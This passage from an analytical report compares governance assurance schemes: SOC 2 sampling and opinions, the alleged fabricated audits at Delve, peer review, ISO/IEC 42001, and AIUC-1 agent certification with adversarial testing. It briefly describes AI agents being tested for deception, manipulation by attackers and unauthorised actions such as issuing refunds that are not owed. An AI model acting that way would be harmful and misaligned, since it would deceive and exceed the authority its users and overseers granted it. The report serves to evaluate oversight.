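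|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 14 |

Auditors commonly sample about 25 instances of a control that operates daily or more often. If they find no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 11%. This limit is less worrying because auditors don't rely on the sample alone. If Halden's software physically prevents an engineer from making an unapproved change, the auditor can test the setting, check that nobody switched it off during the year, and learn more than from testing any number of individual changes.

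These calculations also assume that failures are spread evenly, and failures of governance may not be. Suppose Halden's six senior executives did not sign the code of conduct and the other 594 employees did. A random sample of 25 from the whole company would contain no executives about 77% of the time, and the auditor would then report a perfect result on integrity. The auditor could easily avoid this by testing all six executives and sampling everyone else, but an auditor who uses the same sampling plan for every client may not think to do so.

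Halden's directors review security four times a year, so the auditor can read all four sets of papers and has little need to sample. Reading them all eliminates sampling error for 2026, but it is still weak evidence of how dependable the board is. A board with a one-in-five chance of skipping each review would still complete all four in about 41% of years. The quality of the four reviews matters more, and the auditor cannot use a larger sample to assess it because there are no more reviews to read.

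Some controls, including many of those that matter most in a crisis, may not operate at all during the year. Halden's policy is that the board investigates any serious allegation against the chief executive, and nobody made one in 2026. The auditor can confirm that the policy exists and that the directors know about it, but has to report that there was no opportunity to test whether it works.

### From exceptions to an opinion

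By the end of the examination, Halden's auditor has a list of exceptions. One of the 25 employees had not signed the code. The section on control duties was blank in three of 25 appraisals. The board cancelled its September security review, although the directors received the paper and discussed it in October. The chief executive overrode the bonus formula, and one supposedly independent director owns a large part of a supplier.

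For each criterion, the auditor asks whether the company's other controls were enough to meet it despite these exceptions, rather than comparing the total number with a pass mark. The missing signature almost certainly changes nothing. The late review and the blank appraisals would probably be listed in the results without affecting the opinion. An unqualified, or "clean", opinion can therefore come with several exceptions, and a customer who reads only the first few pages will not see them.

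The bonus is more serious. If it was an isolated case and the board corrected it, the auditor may still conclude that Halden met the criterion on accountability. If the chief executive routinely restored bonuses that managers had lost over security, the auditor should probably qualify the opinion and name that criterion.

The director with the supplier raises a different problem. An auditor could decide that the remaining three independent directors out of seven are enough, but Halden wrote in its system description that it has four. The auditor's opinion also covers whether that description is fair, so Halden would have to correct it or risk a qualified opinion on a fact that any reader can understand.

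Auditors give an adverse opinion when failures are both material and pervasive, meaning that they undermine the report as a whole. Dishonesty among top executives could easily qualify, since many of the company's other controls depend on managers who report honestly. If an auditor discovered that the chief executive had ordered staff to write minutes for a meeting that never took place, the auditor would have reason to doubt everything else that management had provided, including its written confirmation that it had withheld nothing. The sensible course may then be to refuse to give an opinion or to resign.

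### Pressure for fast and easy reports

Much of the work at Halden depended on the auditor having time to be curious. The market for SOC 2 reports increasingly discourages auditors from taking that time, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026). The article quotes the chair and several members of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, but the group did not issue the warning as a formal statement.

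Dozens of software vendors now help companies prepare for a SOC 2 examination. Their tools connect to a company's systems and collect evidence automatically, which is an improvement on emailing screenshots. Most of the vendors are not accounting firms and cannot give an opinion, so they refer customers to networks of accountants. These are often small firms, sometimes with operations overseas, and some of the marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year. Some vendors promise results within weeks or even hours.

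A Type 2 report must cover a period, typically several months, so an honest auditor starting from scratch cannot finish one in hours. The auditors in the Journal of Accountancy article worry that such promises push accounting firms to tick boxes. Terry O'Brien, a director at the compliance firm Schellman, describes reports so alike that only the client's logo differs. According to the article, rushed examinations may also rely too heavily on inquiry. That is an obvious temptation with criteria about integrity and board oversight, because finding out whether the board is independent takes perhaps a day, compared with five minutes to ask.

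Most of the people giving this warning work for established firms that lose business to cheaper ones, so they have a commercial reason to criticize fast reports. The vendors reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. They have a point about collecting evidence, since a tool can confirm in seconds that every laptop has an encrypted disk, and paying an accountant to do it slowly has no benefit. The complaint is much stronger for governance, where evidence is scarce and someone has to interpret it.

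### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous former customer of Delve, a compliance start-up valued at $300 million, alleged that the company fabricated evidence for its customers, wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and relied on audit firms that signed whatever it sent them (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*). Delve denies the allegations.

DeepDelver claims that Delve's software offered customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, which they could adopt with a click, along with ten standard risks that served as a risk assessment. If this is right, an auditor who inspected the minutes would have found a dated document in good order. To discover the problem, the auditor would have needed other evidence of the meeting, such as the directors' calendars or their accounts of what they discussed.

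The remaining evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 of which contained the same sentence about scanning devices for security problems. It also found the same tests and conclusions in all 259 Type 2 reports. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusion before the customer had supplied a description of its company.

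Delve said in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it does not issue reports and that licensed auditors test the controls independently and reach their own opinions. It said that overlapping language is normal because many companies adopt the same controls, and that its board-minute templates are "starting points only".

The point about overlap is reasonable for the wording of controls but much less convincing for test results. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports stated that no customer had left during the examination period of about three months. They also recorded no security incidents and no significant changes to the roles of key staff. Even if each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers, the chance that all 259 lost none would be only about 7%. At 95% each, it would be roughly two in a million.

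Delve could still be right that these were drafts and that auditors did their work afterwards. A draft might contain standard results as placeholders for the auditor to replace. DeepDelver replies that the published versions of several reports were identical to the drafts apart from a signature. The accusation of fake auditing depends mostly on how many auditors changed something in the drafts, and outsiders cannot tell because the post includes only a few final reports.

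A second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, came about two weeks after the first allegations spread. In it, Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, blamed a targeted cyberattack and said the posts relied on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. But Kaushik also apologised to customers and conceded that the company "fell short" of its own standard as it grew. Delve said it had removed some audit firms from its network, stopped all automation that touched auditors' work and offered free re-audits to every active customer. It also promised to make clearer that its templates, including those for board meetings, were only a starting point.

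The spreadsheet was Delve's, since Kaushik says an attacker took it from the company. Delve openly supplied draft reports and templates for board minutes. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers said they were moving to rivals. No court, regulator or accountancy board appears to have ruled on whether anyone committed fraud.

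DeepDelver is not a neutral source. They admit that their company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when Delve's software gave customers false answers about the company's security. Some large buyers never opened the SOC 2 report and only recorded that it existed. Others asked to see the penetration test and risk assessment behind it, and the company lost several deals because it had nothing honest to send them. If this account is accurate, customers who asked for the underlying documents found problems that the auditor had not caught.

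The law firm commentary in Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends more of this scepticism, including asking who performed the audit, what has changed since, and whether the findings are plausible. This is good advice but hard to follow with only one report. SOC 2 reports go to a restricted set of readers, and the statement "no security incidents" looks suspicious only when it appears 259 times across reports. The people who can compare reports are the auditor, the vendor and whoever checks the auditor.

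### Peer review

An American accounting firm that does SOC 2 work under the AICPA's program must have a peer review every three years, in which an independent reviewer from another firm studies how it controls the quality of its work. The reviewer reads the firm's manuals, interviews its staff and examines the files of selected engagements (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025). The selection must include some SOC 1 or SOC 2 examinations if the firm does any. The reviewer then gives a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail.

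Someone who reads the auditor's files can catch failures that a customer who reads only the report cannot. The report may state that the auditor "inspected board minutes", while the file shows which minutes the auditor inspected, when, and what the auditor concluded from them. A file with no notes on the directors' ties would be a poor basis for concluding that the board was independent.

In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers to examine SOC 2 work more closely. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the concern that some firms produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. Such engagements do not conform to professional standards. The guidance warns that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, the reviewer may select several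 files, often about five from different partners, and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports.

Another article in AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) sensibly treats the hours that a firm spends on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor. DeepDelver claims to have received a quote of less than $2,000 for a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 security certificate together. At $150 an hour, that would cover about 13 hours of work for both, and at Halden, tracing the directors' business interests and reading the board papers properly could take most of that time.

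Comparing five files is a good way to catch a firm that copies everything, since two would be enough to make a reviewer suspicious, but it can easily miss a firm that is only occasionally careless. If 5% of a firm's SOC 2 examinations are seriously defective, a random sample of five files would miss all of the defective ones about 77% of the time. Even at 20%, it would miss them all about a third of the time. Reviewers try to improve these odds by selecting riskier engagements.

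A firm that gets a bad review may have to revise its quality procedures or pay an outsider to check its completed work, and the AICPA can have a specialist re-examine the reviewer's conclusions. But reviews are three years apart, so a firm that starts mass-producing reports just after a good review could sign thousands before the next one.

Readers of a SOC 2 report can also easily read too much into the auditor's peer review rating. When the allegations against Delve appeared, Scape, a Delve customer, reassured its own clients by pointing out that its current auditor, Accorp Partners, was peer-reviewed (*Our response to the Delve compliance report*, 2026). DeepDelver accuses Accorp, among other firms, of signing pre-written reports. The accusation may be wrong, but peer review could not settle it, because the AICPA cautions that a review provides no assurance about any individual engagement.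 The reviewer's report may not even mention every defective engagement the reviewer found.

State officials who oversee the process also struggle to get information about it. Most New York firms go through a program run by the Pennsylvania Institute of CPAs, and the New York Peer Review Oversight Committee's *2025 Peer Review Oversight Committee Report* (2026) says the institute still provided only limited information, in line with the AICPA's standards. The committee's staff had to find other sources to keep monitoring firms. However, recent changes to the state's rules have let the committee refer significantly more cases.

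Peer reviewers check only the auditor's work. If a company has a weak control, such as one board briefing a year, and the auditor tested it properly, a peer reviewer would find nothing wrong with the audit file.

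## ISO/IEC 42001 certification of AI management

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023 for organisations of any size that provide or use AI (ISO, 2023). European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in March 2026, but it remains voluntary for companies. Unlike a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes from a certification body and specifically covers how the company manages AI.

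### What the certificate means

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to get the results it wants. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as ISO's management system standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has convinced an auditor that it has a working process for setting AI policy, assessing risks and correcting faults. The auditor has not established that any of the company's models is safe, just as a bakery with a certified quality system can sell mediocre bread if that is the bread it planned to make.

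Some certifiers openly state the limits of their certificates. EY CertifyPoint issued Google a quality certificate that is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance of the organization", given the limits of sample-based assessment. Companies that hold certificates are sometimes less careful. When Google Cloud obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Manfra (2024) told customers in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* that it gave them further assurance that Google's AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". This claim goes well beyond what an audit of a management system can support.

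### The governance clauses

Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to establish an AI policy, provide the resources to carry it out, and ensure that the management system achieves its intended results. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the system. In a note, ISO adds that modelling a responsible culture can be an important sign of commitment. This is the closest the clause comes to SOC 2's "tone at the top", but notes are not requirements.

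Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibility for ensuring that the system conforms to the standard and for reporting back to top management on its performance. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals, by people who can be objective about the work they audit. Under clause 9.3, top management reviews the whole system, including the audit results.

Clause 10 deals with failures to meet requirements, which ISO calls nonconformities. If a team releases a model without the impact assessment that the company's own rules require, the company must complete the assessment, find out why the release went ahead without it, fix the cause and check that the fix worked. This is probably the most useful discipline in the standard, because a company under pressure to ship will otherwise tend to correct only the individual case.

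Annex A lists reference controls. One is to define and allocate roles and responsibilities for AI, so that a named person answers for each task. Another is to set up a process through which people can report concerns about the company's role in an AI system at any point in the system's life. The accompanying guidance recommends confidentiality or anonymity, and protection from reprisals. A company must consider this guidance but need not follow it, and it can omit an Annex A control if it documents a justification.

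### Whether the standard requires an independent board

Clause 5 of ISO/IEC 42001 gives all of its duties to top management, which ISO defines as the people who direct and control an organisation at the highest level. It gives none to the governing body, such as a board of directors, which ISO defines separately as the people accountable for the organisation's performance and conformance. ISO also accepts that some organisations, particularly small ones, have no governing body separate from their managers.

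A company with no independent directors can obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification, whereas SOC 2's criterion CC1.2 calls for a board that is independent from management. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to ISO's guidance on the governance of AI, ISO/IEC 38507, for AI policy and how much risk to accept, but only in notes.

If the management system covers only part of an organisation, "top management" means the people who run that part. For a certificate that covers only a large company's cloud business, that could be the head of the cloud division. An auditor could then confirm every leadership requirement without learning anything about the chief executive.

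### The certification audit

Before the audit, the company writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and excluded. The auditor's work has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents to judge whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and inspects records to find out whether people do what the documents describe. The auditor must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity before the certificate can be issued, but for a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough.

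The certificate lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. If a company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses a surveillance audit, the certification body can suspend the certificate and eventually withdraw it. Schellman, which certified AWS, Anthropic and IBM, lists the current status of its certificates in a public directory, according to its *ISO Business Policy*.

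Accreditation bodies, usually one per country, check the certifiers. Schellman was accredited by the American one, the ANSI National Accreditation Board. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from the Indian accreditation board, NABCB, shows some of what these bodies look for. A certification body must have an enforceable contract with each client that covers all the sites in scope, and it must keep responsibility for its own certification decisions. A company can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited body, so a customer should check for accreditation first.

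The certificate contains much less information than a SOC 2 report. A customer who wants more can ask for the statement of applicability, which shows the controls the company left out. Some companies readily offer more. Microsoft, for example, makes the audit report for its Copilot assistant available to customers along with the certificate.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a set of additional rules for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic had announced their certificates by then, so their first audits predated the rules.

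Strict independence rules bar a certification body from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. The rules also bar it from outsourcing the certification work and from carrying out clients' internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". These rules guard against auditors reviewing their own work, but the client still pays the auditor.

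Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work experience related to AI, either within those four years or in addition to them. Each also needs recent experience auditing management systems and 24 hours of relevant training. The team as a whole must understand the client's technical field and be able to trace an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed.

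One year is not long for someone who has to judge a frontier developer's risk assessments, although the certification body can add technical experts to the team. For up to two years after the year of publication, lead auditors may count information security audits in place of AI management audits. Someone could therefore lead an AI developer's audit in 2027 without ever having taken part in an AI management audit.

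Under ISO's rules, the certification body asks before the audit whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the body decides that it cannot do an adequate audit without the material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. The rule is sensible, but it depends on the body's willingness to turn away a paying client. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability and state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, but ISO does not require it to mention withheld material.

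### Which AI developers hold the certificate

Of the three leading American developers, Google and Anthropic hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and OpenAI does not appear to. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier laboratories to be certified. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July 2026, lists SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates for security and privacy, but no certificate for AI management.

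| Company | Announced or first certified | Scope given on the company's own pages |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | November 2024 | Four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models |
| Google Cloud | December 2024 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | None in the announcement; a help page about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, lists the certificate |
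| Microsoft | March 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
| OpenAI | Not listed in July 2026 | None |

In July 2025 Microsoft announced certification for the models it offers through its Azure cloud service, including some of OpenAI's. Because the certificate is Microsoft's, it is evidence of how Microsoft manages those models once it has them, not of how OpenAI decided to train them.

The scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to determine. The help page suggests that it covers products sold to businesses, but does not rule out a wider scope. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) lists the certificate but not its scope. Anthropic directs readers to its Trust Center for the certificate, and anyone relying on the certificate should read the scope there first.

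#### One scope statement in detail

What a certificate covers depends on the exact wording of its scope statement. For example, A-LIGN (2025) issued a certificate to Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work and is not a frontier developer. The certificate covers all AI-based automation products, platforms and solutions "delivered to AAI customers". The list that follows includes the company's own models and models from suppliers such as Google and Amazon.

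This scope covers only customer products, so it excludes AI tools that only the company's own staff use. The statement does not mention training. An auditor might reasonably examine how the company trained a model it now sells, since that is part of managing the product, but a model that never reaches a customer is outside the scope.

A frontier developer using the same wording could train a powerful model, let its researchers use it for six months, and keep all of that outside the certified system until the first sale. Google Cloud's published scope also consists of products that customers use, and does not name Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.

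Companies can choose a scope closer to development. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate applies to the management system for its Granite language models. A frontier developer could include its training runs and its internal use of new models. ISO leaves each company to set its own scope after considering its circumstances and the needs of the people its AI affects.

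### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The obvious criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is that companies set their own objectives and risk limits. In the hypothetical case discussed earlier, where a developer's chief executive kept a memo about biological weapons from the board, the standard would work better than SOC 2, provided that the new model is in scope. It requires the developer to assess what foreseeable misuse of its AI could do to individuals and societies, so an auditor who found the memo but no matching assessment would have good grounds to record a nonconformity.

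Suppose the company then does the assessment and estimates a 2% chance that the model will give serious help to someone planning a biological attack. It must compare this estimate with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If its limit is 1%, it has to reduce the risk or change its plans, but it can go ahead if the limit is 5%. Two developers with the same model and the same estimate could therefore make opposite decisions and both keep their certificates.

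"Designated management" also approves the risks that remain after the company has applied its controls, and the chief executive who withheld the memo could be the person designated. The auditor has some leverage because the risk assessment process must be designed to give consistent, valid and comparable results. A developer could not easily rate the same danger as high in March and low in June without an explanation, although a consistently reckless company can still meet the requirement.

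The defence is that a standard about process can keep up with technology in a way that a list of tests cannot. For example, Microsoft 365 Copilot originally relied mainly on OpenAI's technology and can now also use Anthropic's Claude models, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues*. Tests written for the original model might have needed revision, but the duties to assess risks and oversee suppliers applied to the new models immediately.

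It is less clear how demanding those duties are in practice. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Copilot's 2026 audit was its second in a row to find no nonconformities. IBM also reported none, after a process that took less than three months, and AWS reported no findings from its surveillance audit. These companies may be well run, and companies have little reason to publicise a bad audit. Research on older ISO standards is a better guide to whether certification changes what companies do.

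The need for flexibility is a good reason to leave particular tests out of the standard, but a much weaker reason to let the same managers set the limit on risk, apply it and accept whatever risk is left. ISO could require independent directors to approve the limit and any decision to accept a risk of mass casualties, and neither rule would need rewriting when the technology changed.

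## AI-specific additions to SOC 2: AIUC-1 and the AI Controls Matrix

A company can get a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without any outsider testing how its AI behaves. Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, which can take actions as well as answer questions, to deal with customers and pay refunds. A SOC 2 auditor would check who can change the agent's settings and whether someone approved the latest change. The auditor would not have to test whether the agent would refund an order that never existed. SOC 2's optional processing integrity category covers accurate processing, but the auditor still tests the company's controls rather than the agent.

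Two newer schemes are meant to fill this gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that includes tests of each agent's behaviour. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a much longer list of controls for companies that build or use AI.

### The six areas of AIUC-1

AIUC launched the standard in 2025 and revises it often. The 15 July 2026 release has 51 requirements in force, according to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

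| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Test at least quarterly whether attackers can manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Have outsiders test for harmful outputs, such as deception or risky advice, at least every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Have outsiders test for invented answers and unauthorised actions, equally often |
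| Accountability | 15 | Name a person who approves each kind of important change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Each requirement comes with controls a company should have and, usually, supplemental ones it may add. AIUC's filing uses unauthorised refunds as an example. The company restricts the agent to approved payment tools, caps the amounts and logs every tool call. An outside tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive payments is a supplemental control, so an agent can be certified without it.

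Some entire requirements are also optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and giving users a way to pause or redirect the agent. Buyers who want these safeguards should therefore check that a certified agent has them.

### What accountability means in AIUC-1

Under E004, the most important accountability requirement, the company must document which changes to its AI system need formal approval, name a lead who is accountable for each, and keep evidence of the approvals. AIUC's examples of such changes are a switch to a different model, a material change to the agent's standing instructions, the removal of a guardrail, and any change that moves performance on the company's tests by 10% or more. E004 is much easier to audit than SOC 2's criterion on accountability because an auditor can list the changes from the engineering records and check whether each one has a named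 approver.

Three more requirements cover written plans for responding to a security breach, a harmful output, and an invented answer that costs a customer a lot of money. Each plan must name the people responsible. For breaches, the company should also decide in advance how to notify customers and regulators and how to preserve evidence. The company must also review every quarter how it makes decisions about its AI, including its choice of model.

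The company must also vet the suppliers of its underlying models, keep logs that would let an investigator reconstruct an incident, and monitor other companies' access to its systems. It needs an acceptable use policy and a way to tell people they are dealing with an AI. It has to identify the laws that apply to it and review the list every six months. Of the remaining requirements in force, those on data storage and processing locations are mandatory, while those on a quality management system and documentation about the AI are optional.

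None of the 15 requirements mentions a board of directors or requires the person who approves a change to be independent of the people who want it. Halden's head of infrastructure, whose bonus depends 60% on launch dates, could be the accountable lead for removing a guardrail. AIUC-1 would then produce a clear record of who approved the removal, which is useful after an accident, but it has no counterpart to SOC 2's points on pay and excessive pressure. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that the standard is no substitute for a bank's board governance.

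### How an agent gets its certificate

The vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses an auditor from those AIUC has accredited. The auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, along with the vendor's policies. AIUC separately tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts, which are designed to make it misbehave. AIUC then reviews the auditor's work and its own test results and decides whether to issue the certificate. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year.

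Schellman (2026), the firm that certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, became the first authorised auditor in February. Accreditation involves a practical test. Sensiba (2026), a Californian accounting firm, received provisional accreditation in the summer, then audited Cresta, which sells AI for customer service, while AIUC watched. It received full accreditation in November. Sensiba names five other auditors: Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind.

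The adversarial tests improve on inspecting documents, and automation lets AIUC test far more than the 25 items an auditor usually samples. If an agent resisted all 3,000 independent prompts in a test, AIUC could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of prompts like these would succeed. At that rate, an agent could still fail up to 1,000 times in a million such prompts. Ordinary customers attack the agent less than AIUC's testers do, so the failure rate in normal use should be lower. But a determined attacker will keep looking for a kind of prompt the testers never tried.

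Three months is also a long time for a product that may change every week. A vendor could pass in January, switch to a new model in February and run it without outside testing until April. E004 requires someone to approve the switch, and another requirement calls for the vendor to run its own tests first. In its filing, AIUC recommends that banks reassess an agent whenever its model, instructions, tools or permissions change materially. A buyer could write the same rule into its contract with the vendor.

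AIUC-1 has spread quickly among companies that build products on other companies' models. KPMG lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the certified organisations. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI to audit firms, announced its own certificate in May. KPMG's certificate covers aIQ Capture, a voice agent that interviews the firm's staff to collect their expertise. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that certification is evidence of rigour but does not eliminate risks. The certificate also covers only that agent, and a KPMG client may be affected by many others.

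### The joint offering with the AICPA

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint certification with AIUC. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. Bramwell reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

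SOC 2 has criteria on integrity and an independent board but no tests of the agent. AIUC-1 provides those tests but does not cover the board, so it makes sense to combine the two, but the limits on SOC 2's scope would remain.

SOC 2 examinations must be done by licensed, independent accountants, and AIUC-1 audits by firms that AIUC has accredited. A firm that wants to do both will presumably need both qualifications, as Schellman and Sensiba have. If so, few firms could offer the combined service at launch, and AIUC would control how quickly that number grew.

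### AIUC's five roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser calls these incentives the most consequential question about the scheme and cites Zack Korman's argument that every step involves a conflict of interest. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous.

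AIUC's roles create several conflicts of interest. It wrote the standard and gains if many companies can meet it. It also runs the tests, and has some reason not to fail a customer who may also buy an insurance policy. Because it decides which auditors may earn fees from AIUC-1, an auditor who thinks its tests are weak has a reason to keep quiet. No outside body accredits AIUC, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 separate organisations do most of these jobs.

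Many of the companies that help shape AIUC-1 also have a stake in it. The standard's consortium had more than 60 security leaders in February 2026, according to Schellman, and KPMG later put the number at more than 250. KPMG itself joined when it got its own certificate. These security leaders know what goes wrong with agents, and most of them buy software as well as make it, so they have some reason to want a demanding standard. But Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked* objects that AI companies help set the standards for their own assessments, and that nobody can impose serious consequences for a wrong opinion.

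AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests miss a weakness, every certified agent may have it.

Another problem is that vendors choose what AIUC certifies. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a vendor can limit the certification to its best-behaved product and leave out some of the tools and data that customers use. AIUC has proposed to the Financial Stability Board a definition of an agent and a broader definition of an "agentic system", which includes tools, permissions and human oversight. If AIUC used the broader definition in AIUC-1, vendors would find it harder to defend such a narrow scope.

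### When insurance rewards honest certification

Accused of a conflict of interest, AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify carefully. If AIUC certifies and insures a bad agent, it has to pay for the damage. Rating agencies in 2007 had no such stake in the bonds they rated.

This is a good argument, and Neely (2026), a consultant in Sydney, takes it further in *AIUC $40m*. Neely argues that insurers who have to price data leaks and manipulated agents will discipline companies faster than any governance framework, and that companies will not be able to deploy an agent nobody will insure.

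The strength of the incentive depends on how much of the harm the insurer pays for. Suppose AIUC earns $150,000 a year from a client in fees and premiums, the policy pays at most $5 million a year, and AIUC keeps all of the insured risk itself. The table compares four defects the client's agent might have. All figures are invented.

| Defect | Chance of harm in a year | Total harm | Expected harm to everyone | Expected cost to AIUC |
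|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays refunds it should not | 90% | $1 million | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Can leak customers' records | 5% | $20 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Causes a harm the policy excludes | 20% | $5 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Could contribute to a catastrophe | 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 million | $5,000 |

AIUC would lose money if it certified and insured an agent with either of the first two defects, so it should insist on repairs. It would make a profit on an agent with either of the other two. The catastrophe has by far the largest expected harm, but AIUC would bear only 1/2,000 of it.

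Damage to AIUC's reputation would add to these costs. A disaster that investigators traced to a certified agent might well put AIUC out of business, but its owners can lose no more than the company is worth. If AIUC were worth $100 million, the expected cost of the catastrophe would rise to about $105,000, still less than the client pays. Neely reports that AIUC has raised $40 million and repeats the premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. One such loss, if the policy didn't cap it, would be five times what AIUC has raised. An insurer can prudently limit its exposure by capping its policies or passing risk to other insurers, but either step reduces its own stake in an honest certificate.

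Insurers also learn from claims. With a thousand certified refund agents, AIUC would soon see which requirements prevented losses and could revise the standard accordingly. Insurers learn about rare harms much more slowly. If 100 agents each had a 0.1% chance a year of contributing to a catastrophe, there would be a 61% chance of no catastrophe in five years, and the claims record would show no sign of the risk.

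Even for ordinary harms, an insurer can certify a mediocre agent and still protect itself by charging a higher premium and excluding the most likely losses. The policy would then be more informative than the certificate. Neely sensibly advises directors to ask their AI vendors who insures them and what the policy excludes. If a certified vendor has no policy with AIUC, AIUC pays no claims on its agent, and the founders' argument does not apply.

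### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance helped to develop AIUC-1, but its own AI Controls Matrix takes a different approach. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, covering the organisation and its suppliers as well as the AI product. The alliance does not test AI agents.

The governance, risk and compliance domain builds on the alliance's older matrix for cloud services. It calls for a governance programme backed by the organisation's leaders, a risk management programme, documented responsibilities, and assessments of the AI's impact. These are sensible and mostly easy to audit. But backing from leaders is a weaker demand than SOC 2's demand for a board "independent from management", because the backing can come from the chief executive.

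Companies use the STAR for AI programme to show that they follow the matrix. At Level 1, a company self-reports by answering a questionnaire about its controls and publishing the answers in the alliance's registry. Level 2 adds an outside audit, for which a company can use ISO/IEC 42001 certification. In March 2026 the alliance also issued guidance for accountants, who can examine controls from the matrix alongside the SOC 2 criteria.

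Unlike the trust services criteria, the AI Controls Matrix does not automatically count as suitable criteria, so an auditor who uses it has to decide whether each control objective is precise enough to audit.

The alliance's guidelines give some help with that. They differ by the organisation's role, so an auditor asks different questions of a bank that uses AI and the developer that supplies it. For the control on managing audits, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells the auditor to ask whether the customer schedules audits according to how critical each AI service is, and how it audits or assesses its providers. A bank will probably pass the second question on to the developer.

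Adoption of the AI Controls Matrix is harder to judge than adoption of AIUC-1. The number of entries in the alliance's registry would be a poor measure of how many companies outsiders have checked, because a company can be listed at Level 1 by assessing itself.

### The agent and the model beneath it

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that assessing a model alone cannot establish whether a bank has safely set up an agent on top of it. Assessing an agent alone also cannot establish whether the model beneath it is safe. The shop's refund agent may pass every test because it can only look up orders and pay small sums, even if the underlying model would help a user of another product make a weapon.

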